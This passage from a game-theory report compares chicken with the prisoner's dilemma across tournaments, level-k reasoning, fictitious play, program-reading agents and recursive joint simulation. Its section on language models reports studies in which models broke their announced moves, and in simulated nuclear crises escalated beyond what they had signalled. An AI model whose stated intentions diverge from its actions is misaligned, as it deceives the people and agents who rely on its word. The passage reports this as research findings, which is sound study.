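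*Differences between the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game* (Carlsson and Jönsson, 2002) compared the two games under noise. *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game* (Au, Kraus and Nau, 2007) reported a chicken tournament between programs written by the 37 students of an advanced AI class. The payoff was 4 each when both players swerved and 0 each when both went straight. When only one swerved, it got 3 and the other got 5. Every program played every other program and itself for 300 rounds, though the students knew only that there would be at least 50. Each action had a 10% chance of being flipped. A program could not see its payoffs or whether its own action had been flipped.

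The researchers repeated the tournament 1,000 times and compared the results with those of a 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition that also had noise. Their chicken figures show the moves the programs chose, while the dilemma figures show the moves after noise. Applying the 10% flips to the chicken choices makes the two comparable. The dilemma figures exclude entrants who submitted teams of programs that sacrificed their own scores to help one member finish first.

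| | Both swerve | Only one swerves | Both go straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, as chosen | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Chicken, after noise | 36% | 56% | 7% |
| Dilemma, after noise | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The average score supports the 7% figure. Every outcome except a crash gives the two players an average of 4, and the programs averaged 3.70, so they must have crashed in about 7% of rounds. Most of these crashes were accidents.

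The programs chose to go straight 32% of the time. If they had done this without regard to each other, both would have chosen it in about 10% of rounds instead of 2%, so they were clearly responding to their opponents. Mostly, one program gave way and kept doing so. A program that had been the only one to choose to swerve chose to go straight in the next round just 3% of the time. The loss from giving way was fairly small in this tournament, at 1 point compared with mutual swerving, while the loss from a crash was 4. In the running game, the corresponding losses are 2 and 10.

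The highest-scoring programs often went straight, whatever the opponent did. Au and colleagues think this made their opponents easier to predict, because swerving is the obvious best reply to a player who keeps going straight. It also protected the programs from noise, since they weren't reacting to individual moves.

The researchers then added a filter to each program to help it ignore accidents. The filter looks for simple rules in the opponent's behaviour, such as swerving whenever both players swerved in the round before. Once a rule has held several times, the filter treats any break in it as an accident and shows the program the move the rule predicts. Seven of the nine programs that used this technique in the 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition finished in the top ten. In chicken, 71% of the filter's corrections were right, but the average score rose only from 3.70 to 3.74.

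More surprisingly, the filter reduced mutual swerving from 38% to 33% of choices. Programs with the filter went straight against a swerving opponent 36% of the time, up from 30%. The paper doesn't explain this shift. Perhaps a program that is exploiting its opponent no longer backs off when the opponent goes straight by accident. Overlooking accidents, which helps preserve cooperation in the dilemma, can just as easily preserve exploitation in chicken.

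### Taking turns

The tournament programs almost never took turns. After a round in which only one program went straight, the two swapped roles in the next round 0.6% of the time. Over two rounds, taking turns would have given each program 5 and 3 points, the same total as the two 4s it would get if both swerved each time.

Alternating beats mutual swerving when the winner's and loser's payoffs add up to more than the two players' combined payoff from mutual swerving. In the running game they add up to −1, compared with 0 for mutual swerving, and in Littman and Stone's chicken game they add up to 5, compared with 6, so alternating is worse in both. If the payoff for going straight alone in the running game were 4 instead of 1, alternating would give each player an average of 1, compared with 0 for mutual swerving.

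The players would still have to settle who goes straight first, which is itself a game of chicken because both would rather go first. With that payoff of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the player who goes first averages 1.16 per round and the other averages 0.84. The second player still prefers alternating to mutual swerving as long as the discount factor is above 1/2.

Once the players in chicken have settled the order of turns, neither gains by breaking it, however impatient they are, because each round's outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In the running dilemma, by contrast, the player whose turn it is to swerve would rather go straight. If breaking the pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, the players need a discount factor of at least 1/2 to keep taking turns.

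The difference matters most when the players know which round is the last. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players then have a reason to defect in that round, even when it is their turn to cooperate, but in chicken, a player whose turn it is to swerve still prefers swerving to crashing.

Engle-Warnick (2007), in *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, had people play games including hawk–dove and chicken for an unknown number of rounds. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, looked for turn-taking over a fixed number of rounds, with and without non-binding messages ("cheap talk"). Two of their three games have a dominant strategy, as the prisoner's dilemma does, so their experiment is a harder test of turn-taking than chicken would be.

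*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that 10–20% of people typically still cooperate in the last round of a repeated dilemma, even though selfish reasoning favours defecting.

### Language models

There is little evidence on how language models play repeated chicken. Affonso notes that earlier studies of how these models play games concentrated on a few models and on variants of the prisoner's dilemma. His study covers 25 models and 38 games, including ordinary chicken and a version with a larger penalty for crashing.

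The prompt explains the rules and payoffs in words, gives the full history of play, and states the number of rounds, which is ten for most games. It labels the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, so a model can't simply react to words like "cooperate". Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination. Another nine models, which were more advanced, played only fixed strategies, with one trial each. Chicken had four fixed strategies.

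Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking based on how often they went straight in the chicken games. The models differed far more in ten games of cooperation, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Seventeen models cooperated less than half the time, and at least 12 of those must also have scored below 0.09 on the risk index. A model's willingness to defect in the dilemma is therefore a poor guide to whether it will risk a crash.

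Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme outputs, but the payoffs alone may explain the difference, since going straight in chicken is a mistake against an opponent who does the same. The study describes the chicken payoffs only in words, so it's hard to tell how cautious the models were compared with an equilibrium player.

This caution may make the models easy to exploit. A rate of 0.09 is just below the running game's threshold of 1/9, so the best reply would be to go straight. A fixed Bully would profit from such a model unless the model retaliated. Many of the models do retaliate in the cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and under 5% of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. A model that did the same in chicken would keep crashing into a Bully. We can't tell from an average over different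 opponents whether a model would do that or give way.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of high-stakes scenarios, found a similar gap between the games. Both models cooperated in 77% of chicken scenarios but only 47% of prisoner's dilemma scenarios. Models that defected in the dilemma had some tendency to defect in chicken too. Because the scenarios were separate, these figures are better evidence of how a model might start a repeated game than of how it would respond to being exploited.

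Models can be much less accommodating with a different prompt. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave language models personalities and had them play snowdrift, another name for chicken. On average, the models cooperated only 53% of the time. Those with a "feeling" personality cooperated more than those with a "thinking" personality, but the two groups' payoffs didn't differ significantly, although the "thinking" models had gained by exploiting the others in the prisoner's dilemma. The study also had 50 agents play both games in networks for 20 rounds. They cooperated most in regular networks, where every agent had the same number of neighbours.

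Other experiments test whether models do what they announce, which matters in chicken because a player wants others to believe it will go straight. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their announcements over ten rounds. One of its games, the volunteer's dilemma, resembles chicken with more players, since everyone loses if nobody volunteers but each player hopes someone else will. GPT broke 29% of its announcements in this game, Claude 62% and Llama 66%. In the diner's dilemma, where friends split a bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish, GPT broke 97% and Claude 27%. So a model that is fairly reliable in one game may be very unreliable in another.

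Even an unreliable announcement could make an opponent swerve in chicken. If a model announces that it will go straight and breaks 66% of such announcements, there is still a 34% chance that it will go straight. In the running game, that is about three times the probability above which the opponent should swerve.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) compared signals with actions in simulated nuclear crises between Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Like chicken, these crises involve threats that could end badly for both sides, though their payoffs are less simple. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude's signals while little was at stake would have underestimated how far it would go as the crisis escalated.

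A new version of a model can also make its predecessor's record misleading. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, while it rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. If a delivery company updated its robot's model overnight, the other robots in the lane might keep responding to it as if it still behaved like the old one.

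## Reasoning in levels about a single game

The learning algorithms, students' programs and language models all had earlier rounds to respond to. Two robots that meet only once have none, so each has to predict the other by reasoning alone.

### Best replies to imagined players

Economists often describe this kind of reasoning with *level-k* models. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and follows a simple rule, such as tossing a coin. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and picks the best reply. A level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1, and so on. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveyed the experiments and found that most people take one to three of these steps.

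*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives examples from a game in which a player earns a bonus for picking the box just to the left of the opponent's. In one version, box 11 is just to the left of box 20. A level-1 player expects everyone to pick 20, so she picks 11. A level-2 player expects others to reason this way and pick 11, so she picks the box to the left of 11.

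In chicken, level 1's choice depends on what level 0 does. If level 0 tosses a coin, level 1 swerves, because swerving averages −1 and going straight averages −4.5. If level 0 always swerves, level 1 goes straight.

| Level | Dilemma | Chicken, if level 0 swerves | Chicken, if level 0 tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swerves or tosses a coin | Swerves | Tosses a coin |
| 1 | Goes straight | Goes straight | Swerves |
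| 2 | Goes straight | Swerves | Goes straight |
| 3 | Goes straight | Goes straight | Swerves |
| 4 | Goes straight | Swerves | Goes straight |

In the prisoner's dilemma, going straight (defecting) is the best reply to either action, so the answer stays the same from level 1 onward. In chicken, the best reply to each action is the other one, so each further level of reasoning reverses the answer.

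A player who thinks further ahead than the opponent doesn't necessarily do better. Suppose a level-0 player tosses a coin. A level-2 player goes straight against a level-1 player, who swerves. But a level-3 player expects a level-2 opponent to go straight, so she swerves and takes the −2. A level-4 player crashes into a level-2 player because she expected level 3. Two level-2 players also crash, because each expected level 1.

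A population of players at different levels can do surprisingly well in some games and badly in others. Crawford and colleagues consider two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Both get nothing if they both enter or both stay out. If half the players are at levels that enter, exactly one firm enters in half of all pairings, more often than in the mixed equilibrium. In this report's game of chicken, the same split does much worse than the mixed equilibrium. If half the players go straight, a quarter of all meetings are crashes and the average payoff is −2.75, compared with −0.22 in the mixed equilibrium. The games differ because the two ways of failing to coordinate are equally bad for the firms, whereas in chicken each player gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash.

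The choice at level 1 also depends on the payoffs. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) uses a version of chicken that pays each player 30 if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 20 and the other gets 70. Against a coin-tosser, going straight averages 35 and swerving averages 25, so the level-1 player goes straight.

*Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno, 2016) compares such games by the ratio of two amounts. The first is the loss a player avoids by swerving when the other goes straight, and the second is what she gains by going straight when the other swerves. The ratio is 8 in the running game and 1/2 in Levin and Zhang's. A level-1 player, who assumes the opponent chooses by coin toss, swerves if the ratio is above 1. With the running game's other payoffs unchanged, this happens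 when a crash is worse than −3. Making the crash even worse doesn't change the choice at any level, although players in the mixed equilibrium would swerve much more often.

### Allowing for other kinds of opponent

In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a player expects a mixture of opponents from all the lower levels. This avoids the odd assumption that a level-4 player is certain the opponent is at level 3. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues cite work by Camerer and others, who found that a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5 steps fits many experiments. In that distribution, about 81% of players take two steps or fewer.

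In the dilemma this makes no difference, but in chicken it can stop the alternation. Suppose level-0 players toss a coin and each higher-level player uses this distribution, leaving out their own level and those above it. A level-1 player swerves as before. A level-2 player expects 40% coin-tossers and 60% level-1 players, so they put the chance that the opponent goes straight at 20%, which is above the threshold of 1/9, and they swerve too. A level-3 player puts the chance at 13.8% and also swerves.

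Every level above 0 swerves. Coin-tossers always make up at least 22.3% of the imagined opponents, so the chance that the opponent goes straight never falls below 11.16%, just above the threshold of 1/9 (11.11%). If people averaged 2 steps of reasoning instead of 1.5, level 3 would go straight. A slightly different guess about how much other people think can therefore change whether any sophisticated player goes straight.

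None of these players considers that the opponent might reason exactly as she does. Levin and Zhang add this possibility. Their player believes that the opponent is naive with probability λ and reasons exactly as she does with probability 1 − λ. She plays a best reply to this mixture, and in equilibrium she is right about how the second kind of opponent plays.

Suppose naive players toss a coin in the running game. If λ is above 2/9, the naive players alone push the chance of meeting someone who goes straight above 1/9. Two of these reasoners therefore both swerve, because each suspects the other may be naive. If λ is below 2/9, the game again has the three equilibria of ordinary chicken, and the players have to work out who yields. With Levin and Zhang's payoffs, the same suspicion makes both players go straight and crash if λ is above 2/3.

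Levin and Zhang fitted λ to data from a game in which players take turns deciding whether to stop. The best-fitting value was highest when students played each other and lowest when chess players played each other. People apparently expect fewer naive players among opponents they respect. In the running example, this expectation would remove the reason for both players to swerve.

A player capable of many steps of reasoning may play at a low level because it believes its opponent takes fewer. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) distinguishes this belief from a limit on how many steps the player can take. A very capable AI agent, for example, could behave like a level-1 player because it expects its opponent to toss a coin. More computing power wouldn't change its choice unless it also changed that expectation.

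### Averaging the imagined rounds

A player can reply to the average of all the opponent's imagined actions instead of only the latest one. In *fictitious play*, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and gives the best reply to those frequencies. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, note that its inventors originally meant it as a way to compute equilibria, or perhaps as a model of what players think before they play, and not as a theory of how people learn from repeated play.

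Suppose two identical robots each imagine a series of rounds of chicken, starting with one in which both swerve. Going straight is the best reply to an opponent who has always swerved, so both go straight in the second round. Each has now seen the other go straight half the time, which is far above 1/9, so both swerve. They keep swerving while the frequency falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they also swerve when it is exactly 1/9, they next go straight in round 11, once it has fallen to 1/10. They go straight again in round 20 and every ninth round after that.

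The frequency of going straight approaches 1/9, as in the mixed equilibrium. But the robots always choose the same action, so they crash whenever they go straight.

| Outcome in 81 rounds | Mixed equilibrium | Identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 64 | 72 |
| Only one swerves | 16 | 0 |
| Both go straight | 1 | 9 |
| Average payoff for each | −0.22 | −1.11 |

Each robot correctly estimates how often the other goes straight, but misses that they always go straight at the same time. Fudenberg and Kreps object to calling this convergence to a mixed equilibrium, because the frequencies settle while the players keep switching actions together. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* makes the same point about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where the frequencies can also match the equilibrium even though the average payoffs don't.

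*On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (2010) analyses this problem for two radio transmitters that each choose one of two channels and may interfere if they choose the same one. If both use fictitious play and start with the same beliefs, they can keep switching channels at the same time forever. Each ends up believing that the other uses each channel half the time, and their payoff can be worse than in any equilibrium. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes this as a general weakness of fictitious play in games where the players need to do different things. Randomising or breaking ties differently helps in some cases.

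In chicken, a tiny difference between the robots is enough to break the pattern. Suppose robot B starts with one extra imagined round in which A swerved. Both still go straight in round 2 and then swerve for a while, but B's estimate falls below 1/9 first, so in round 10 B goes straight while A swerves. This makes A more inclined to swerve and B more inclined to go straight, so they do the same in every later round. Fudenberg and Kreps show that once fictitious play reaches an outcome like this, in which each player would lose by changing alone, it stays there. In the dilemma, the robots reach such an outcome in their first calculated round, when both defect.

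Fudenberg and Kreps also studied players whose payoffs vary slightly and privately from round to round, so that even similar players sometimes choose differently. They proved that play then converges to the mixed equilibrium in two-player games where each player has two actions and there is no other equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply to chicken, which has two others.

The robots still have to turn their imagined rounds into one real action. If both imagine 20 rounds and do what they did in the last one, they crash. If both imagine 21, they both swerve. Each robot could instead use the frequencies from its imagined rounds and go straight with probability 1/9. They would then average −0.22, as long as they randomized independently.

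### Strategies about strategies

So far, each player has predicted an action and replied to it. A player who can read the opponent's program can also predict how the opponent would react to different actions, and choose an action with those reactions in mind. Diffractor, a writer on agent foundations, arranges the possibilities into a hierarchy in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*. I number its tiers from 0 to distinguish them from the earlier levels.

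| Tier | What the player looks at | What the player chooses | Example in chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: acting | Nothing | An action | Go straight |
| 1: reacting | The opponent's action | An action | Swerve if the opponent goes straight, otherwise go straight |
| 2: planning | How the opponent reacts | An action | Go straight, because the opponent will react by swerving |
| 3: choosing reactions | How the opponent plans | A way of reacting | Go straight whatever the opponent does, so that a planner sees this and swerves |
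| 4: choosing plans | How the opponent chooses reactions | A way of planning | Go straight even against someone who will never swerve, so that the opponent gains nothing by becoming such a player |

From tier 2 upwards, a player takes the opponent's strategy from the tier below and returns a strategy two tiers below her own. This lets two players on neighbouring tiers reach a pair of actions. Suppose A is on tier 3 and B is on tier 2. A sees from B's strategy that B will choose the best action given A's reactions, so A adopts the reaction "go straight whatever B does". B sees this reaction and swerves. A goes straight, so A gets 1 and B gets −2.

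Diffractor's example of tier 3 is a driver who puts a rock on the accelerator if the opponent is someone who would be intimidated by it. Diffractor thinks people reach tier 4 naturally. For example, someone who refuses to give in to threats, so that nobody has a reason to make them, is choosing a way of planning with the opponent's choice of reactions in mind.

A player one tier above an opponent who always gives the best reply wins at chicken because she chooses the action he replies to. This is the main difference from level-k reasoning, where the level-3 player above correctly predicted that a level-2 opponent would go straight but couldn't change that. A tier-2 player also predicts her opponent's action, but that action depends on her own. She is in the same position as Schelling's driver without a steering wheel, except that her opponent learns of her choice by reading or predicting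 it.

Being on a higher tier helps a player exploit an opponent who responds to incentives, but it gives no advantage against one who doesn't adapt. For example, if a tier-1 player has the rule "go straight whatever the other does", a tier-2 player who reads this rule can do no better than swerve.

Going up a tier has a different effect in the dilemma, because a tier-3 player can use the conditional commitment that was no help to prisoners in separate cells and cooperate only if the opponent does. A planner who reads this rule cooperates. In *My take on higher-order game theory*, Nisan suggests a greedier rule for the tier-3 player, which is to cooperate with a probability equal to 51% of the opponent's probability of cooperating. With the running payoffs, an opponent who always cooperates then averages −0.98, slightly better than the −1 from always defecting, and the player who set the rule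 averages 0.49.

This is close to the limit of 1/2 that one robot could extract from another in the repeated dilemma. In both games, a player one tier up can push the opponent almost down to the minmax payoff. She has to offer some cooperation to do this in the dilemma, but in chicken she only has to go straight.

### Two players on the same tier

Diffractor's hierarchy works only if one player is above the other. Suppose both are on tier 1 and each plays the best reply to the other's action, so that each action depends on the other. If both start by swerving and keep revising at the same time, they both switch to driving straight and crash, then both switch back to swerving, and the cycle never ends.

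We could instead look for a Nash equilibrium. A standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the players can randomise, but chicken has three, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Nisan proposes judging an agent by its worst consistent outcome. For a player who gives best replies against a copy of herself, that outcome is −2, which she could have guaranteed without any reasoning by swerving.

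When both players are on tier 2, neither has the information she needs, because each is waiting to find out how the other reacts to actions. If each assumes that the other is on tier 1, both go straight and crash. A program that works out its opponent's tier and goes one higher doesn't help either, because two copies of it would each keep trying to go one tier above the other forever.

Diffractor considers giving each player two strategies on neighbouring tiers, so that either player's upper strategy can meet the other's lower one. The result may then depend on which player uses the upper strategy. In chicken, that player goes straight and the other swerves. Choosing who uses the upper strategy is therefore the original game of chicken again, and it can start a *commitment race*, in which each agent tries to commit before learning what the other has committed to.

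With three players, even being one tier above both opponents isn't enough, because the other two still face each other on the same tier after the top player has chosen a strategy.

### The metathreat hierarchy

*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) proposed a hierarchy in which agents at the same level do have a defined outcome. The hierarchy is named after a tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate, the second is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the first threat, and so on. An infinite tower can sustain some bad agreements, because each threat has another above it to enforce it. Kosoy wanted to limit the tower to a finite height and see which agreements survived.

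At the lowest level, each player reacts using a rule that takes the opponent's latest action and some random coin flips and returns an action. The two rules run against each other in an imagined series, with both players reacting at every step, and each player's payoff is their long-run average. At the next level, the rules take and return these lower-level rules instead of actions. To get back down to an action, the players draw strategies from the long-run distribution at each level.

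The long-run average has to be the same wherever the series starts. Kosoy ensures this by requiring every rule to have at least one action that it might choose whatever the opponent does. Exact tit-for-tat has no such action. Two exact tit-for-tat players keep swerving if they start by swerving and keep crashing if they start by crashing, so their average depends on the start. A tit-for-tat player with a tiny chance of forgiving an opponent meets the requirement, because there is always some chance that it will swerve. Wherever two of these players start, they eventually both swerve and then keep swerving.

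Kosoy conjectures that players in the dilemma would choose rules like this, and that mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium at this level. Kosoy assumes that players choose rules partly at random, favouring better ones more and more strongly. This rules out mutual defection by players who always defect, because they would drift towards other rules that do just as well against a constant defector and better against other opponents.

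The same procedure gives a less reassuring answer for chicken. Suppose each player gives the best reply, except for a tiny chance of swerving when she should go straight. If one is going straight and the other is swerving, they usually stay that way for a long time. When the one going straight eventually swerves by accident, they alternate between both swerving and both crashing until another accident leaves one going straight and the other swerving. They spend about a quarter of the series in each of the four cells and average −2.75. The outcome is now well defined, but both would do much better if they always swerved.

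They could each get 0 by playing the forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and neither could gain by switching rules. But, as in the ordinary repeated game, a player who always goes straight and an opponent who always gives way are also in equilibrium. Kosoy's argument against constant defectors doesn't obviously remove this equilibrium.

Kosoy leaves open whether metathreat equilibria are always *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. A proof that they are would rule out crashes in chicken, but it wouldn't determine who has to yield, so one player could still exploit the other. The outcome where A goes straight and B swerves is efficient, because any change that helps B hurts A.

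Diffractor likes the way this hierarchy handles equals and larger groups, but says that little is known about it. The long-run series also correlates the players' choices, as if they could both see the same coin flips. Two agents who meet once would need some way to arrange this correlation.

### What imagined rounds lack

In the metathreat hierarchy, as in repeated play, players react to each other over a long series and care about the average, but they don't receive the payoffs along the way. Robot A in the repeated game might lose 20 in two crashes to convince newcomers that it was stubborn. Two reasoners can imagine a thousand crashes without losing anything, so mounting losses never force either of them to give in. An imagined crash also doesn't show that a player would risk a real one.

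The robots may also have no shared record of the imagined rounds. After a real meeting on Monday, both know which of them pulled in. But two robots using fictitious play might imagine the series separately, each starting with the extra round in which the other swerved. Each would then conclude that it had won by round 10, and they would crash when they met. A reader of Demski raised a related distinction between repeated play with and without memory of earlier games.

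Finally, the opponent a player imagines may not be much like the real one. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) points out that level-k reasoning happens entirely in one player's mind, and that her opponent may not really be at the level she assumes. If two level-2 players crash, each learns that she was wrong about the other, but she can use what she learned only if they play again.

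## When simulating the interaction is the same as repeating it

Demski argued that players can treat the games they work out in their heads as earlier rounds of a repeated game. Unlike real rounds, imagined ones yield no payoffs, and the two players may not imagine the same ones. A later theorem shows that Demski's claim is exactly right in one case, where both players watch the same simulation and neither knows whether it is inside a simulation itself.

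### Earlier and later in logical time

Demski begins with a chess player who considers moving her bishop. She imagines the game that would follow, loses it within a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so he calls the imagined game earlier in *logical time*. Logical time orders decisions by what reasoning each one depends on, rather than by when they happen. He asks readers not to take the idea too seriously, and doesn't want anyone to define it formally.

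An agent that predicts an event is trying to be later in logical time than that event, so two agents that predict each other compete to be later. Being later usually helps because the later agent knows more, but in Chicken the later agent can end up having to swerve.

The earlier rounds in his argument can be the same game between players who have had less time to think. Suppose two delivery robots will meet once and can each think for ten seconds. Each works out what both would do after one second of thought, then what both would do after two seconds if they knew the one-second results, and so on. The real choice is the tenth round, and a tit-for-tat robot copies what the other did in the simulated ninth round.

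In chicken, a robot can commit early by deciding after one second to drive on and ignoring everything it works out later. If the other robot thinks for all ten seconds, it discovers this and pulls in.

The folk theorem applies to repeated-game strategies, so almost any outcome becomes possible, including very bad ones. Demski sees this as a serious problem. He cites Yoav Shoham and colleagues, who pointed out that players in a repeated game are always both learning from and teaching each other, and that the two are hard to separate. A robot that keeps driving on in the early rounds is teaching the other, which has learned when it starts pulling in. If both robots insist on teaching, they will crash.

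Playing the whole series many times to find the best strategy doesn't solve this. If a player remembers the earlier series, all the series form one longer game, and if she forgets them, she can't learn from them. A commenter, JenniferRM, suggested imagining many series between different kinds of player and adopting whichever strategy does best, much as people adopt tit-for-tat because it wins tournaments. In chicken, the best strategy would depend on which opponents the player imagined, as it did in the choice between Bully and Godfather.

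Demski returned to the argument in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy before looking at any information.) He says that reasoning about each other turns a game into an iterated one, which in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best for each player as long as the other cooperates too, so the players only have to avoid the bad equilibrium. Chicken doesn't improve in the same way, because it already has several equilibria in a single play and the players disagree about which is the bad one.

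It also isn't obvious which repeated-game strategy the agents should use. In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski reconsidered his assumption that something like tit-for-tat is correct. A Pavlov player repeats an action that went well for her and changes one that went badly, so she needs to know only whether things are going well for her. If one of two Pavlov players goes straight by accident in chicken, they crash in the next round and then both go back to swerving. After the same accident, two tit-for-tat players would keep taking turns exploiting each other. The Pavlov crash does no harm in an imagined round, but each player loses 10 if that round turns out to be real.

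To cooperate, an agent in an imagined round needs a reason to care about later rounds, not just knowledge of earlier ones. Demski discusses agents that use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to logical claims before they are proved or refuted. These agents learn to predict each other well by studying similar agents in similar situations, but each considers only the payoff of its one decision. They end up close to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players follow signals, such as traffic lights, that none of them gains by ignoring. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

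### Whether the players share a history

Another commenter, dranorter, asked when agents would have a reason to use compatible versions of logical time. In dranorter's example, a traveller stranded in the desert gets a lift only if the driver believes his promise to pay on arrival. If the driver sees that the traveller is lying, repeating the promise won't help. The traveller has to show that he has since learned from imagined attempts that ended badly. He could easily do this by mentioning a detail from one of the attempts if both had imagined the same ones. But dranorter doubts that agents will always be able or willing to share a series of imagined attempts.

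This doubt seems more serious in chicken than in the dilemma. Two players who both want to cooperate in the dilemma would accept any series in which they both did. In chicken, each player prefers a series in which the other learned to swerve, and if both act on the series they prefer, they crash.

A third commenter, migueltorrescosta, wanted to separate repeated play with memory from repeated play without it. Players without memory couldn't look up earlier games, so they couldn't play tit-for-tat, but they could still adjust their estimates of what the opponent will do and so learn to play the single game. Demski replied that this isn't a principled distinction, because the player still depends on the earlier games. For instance, a learning method could check whether going straight teaches the opponent to swerve, and if so, learn to always go straight. A fixed Bully profits in this way from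 a learner with no memory of past rounds.

The distinction still seemed partly right to dranorter. An agent might calculate exactly what its opponent will do but refuse to look at some of the result, which would keep it in the "logical past". Memory could then be incomplete in a different way at every step, and the series would no longer divide neatly into rounds. In chicken, an agent has a motive for refusing to look, because it can't give way to a threat it hasn't seen.

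*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* instead treats neither player as coming first. If two programs can read each other, each may base its choice on the other's, which makes a loop. The post's examples are programs that search for proofs, such as FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation is a stable loop, and each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do.

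The post's ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. In chicken, defecting means going straight and cooperating means swerving. When two copies play each other, both swerve, because neither can prove that the other will. Any such proof would make both go straight, which would contradict the proof.

Repeated rounds can give the same result. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski treats "provable" as meaning "true in every round so far". FairBot then cooperates until its opponent first defects, and defects from then on. Two ContrarianBots both go straight in the first round, because with no earlier rounds it is trivially true that the other has always swerved. After they crash, this is no longer true, so both swerve in every later round. In the discussion under the *Strategic Time* post, its author says they expect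 a strong correspondence between stable loops and equilibria of iterated games, but does not prove it.

### A simulation that both players watch

The players can avoid disagreeing about the imagined rounds if something else runs them and shows both players the results. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed one such arrangement, which they call *recursive joint simulation*. Suppose robots A and B will meet once in the lane, and a computer they both trust has copies of both. Before they act, the computer does the following.

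1. It draws a random number. With probability 1 − *p* it refuses to simulate anything, and the record of earlier choices is empty.
2. With probability *p* it instead runs this entire procedure on copies of A and B, starting from step 1, and keeps the record that comes back.
3. It shows the record to both robots. Each then chooses to swerve or go straight, without seeing what the other is choosing.
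4. It adds the two choices to the end of the record and returns it.

The outermost run is the real one. The robots carry out its choices and receive the payoffs, while the copies' choices have no direct effect on the world. Since step 2 starts the procedure again, a simulation can contain another simulation, and so on until the computer does not start another. With *p* at 0.9, there are ten levels on average, including the real one.

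Suppose the computer runs two nested simulations and then refuses to run a third. The innermost copies see an empty record, and both swerve. The copies one level up see that result and swerve too. The real robots then see two rounds of mutual swerving and make their own choice. The computer starts the outermost simulation first, but the innermost copies choose first, so they play round 1 and the real robots play the last round.

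Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to repeating the game with discount factor *p*. The first of the proof's two steps is to show that the procedure is the same as a repeated game of unknown length in which the players receive only the last round's payoff. A robot that sees four earlier results knows it is in round 5, but not whether round 5 is the last.

Second, counting only the last round's payoff gives the same expected payoffs as taking a discounted average over all rounds. Round 1 is the last with probability 1 − *p*, round 2 with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and round *k* with probability *p*^(*k* − 1)(1 − *p*). These are also the rounds' weights in the discounted average. With *p* at 0.9, they are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. The expected payoffs match for every pair of strategies, so the two settings have the same Nash equilibria.

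The folk theorem therefore applies as well, with *p* in place of the discount factor, and it holds for any number of players.

A robot choosing its move also faces the same probabilities as a player in a repeated game. The probability that it is real is 1 − *p*, however long its record is. The probability that it is *n* levels away from reality is *p*^*n*(1 − *p*), which is also the probability that a repeated game goes on for exactly *n* more rounds. Philosophers have proposed rival methods for assigning such probabilities when an agent may face the same decision more than once without remembering it. Most of these methods give the same answer here, because no two levels have records of the same length.

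The equivalence covers expected payoffs but not risk. Suppose A always drives on, while B resists for two rounds and then always gives way. With a discount factor of 0.99, A averages 0.78 in both games. In the repeated game, A is certain to crash twice and then win every later round. In the simulated game, A has a 98% chance of winning the one real encounter and a 2% chance of crashing. A company that could absorb two small collisions, but not one large one, might care about the difference.

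### The two running games inside the simulation

Suppose both robots swerve as long as the record shows only mutual swerving, and that in the dilemma they both drive on forever after an offence. A robot with a clean record considers driving on. If it is real, which has probability 1 − *p*, it gains 1. If it is a copy, it gains nothing and lowers the real payoff from 0 to −1, because the real robots will see the offence in their record and drive on. The robot therefore has no expected gain from driving on if *p* is at least 1 − *p*, or equivalently at least 1/2.

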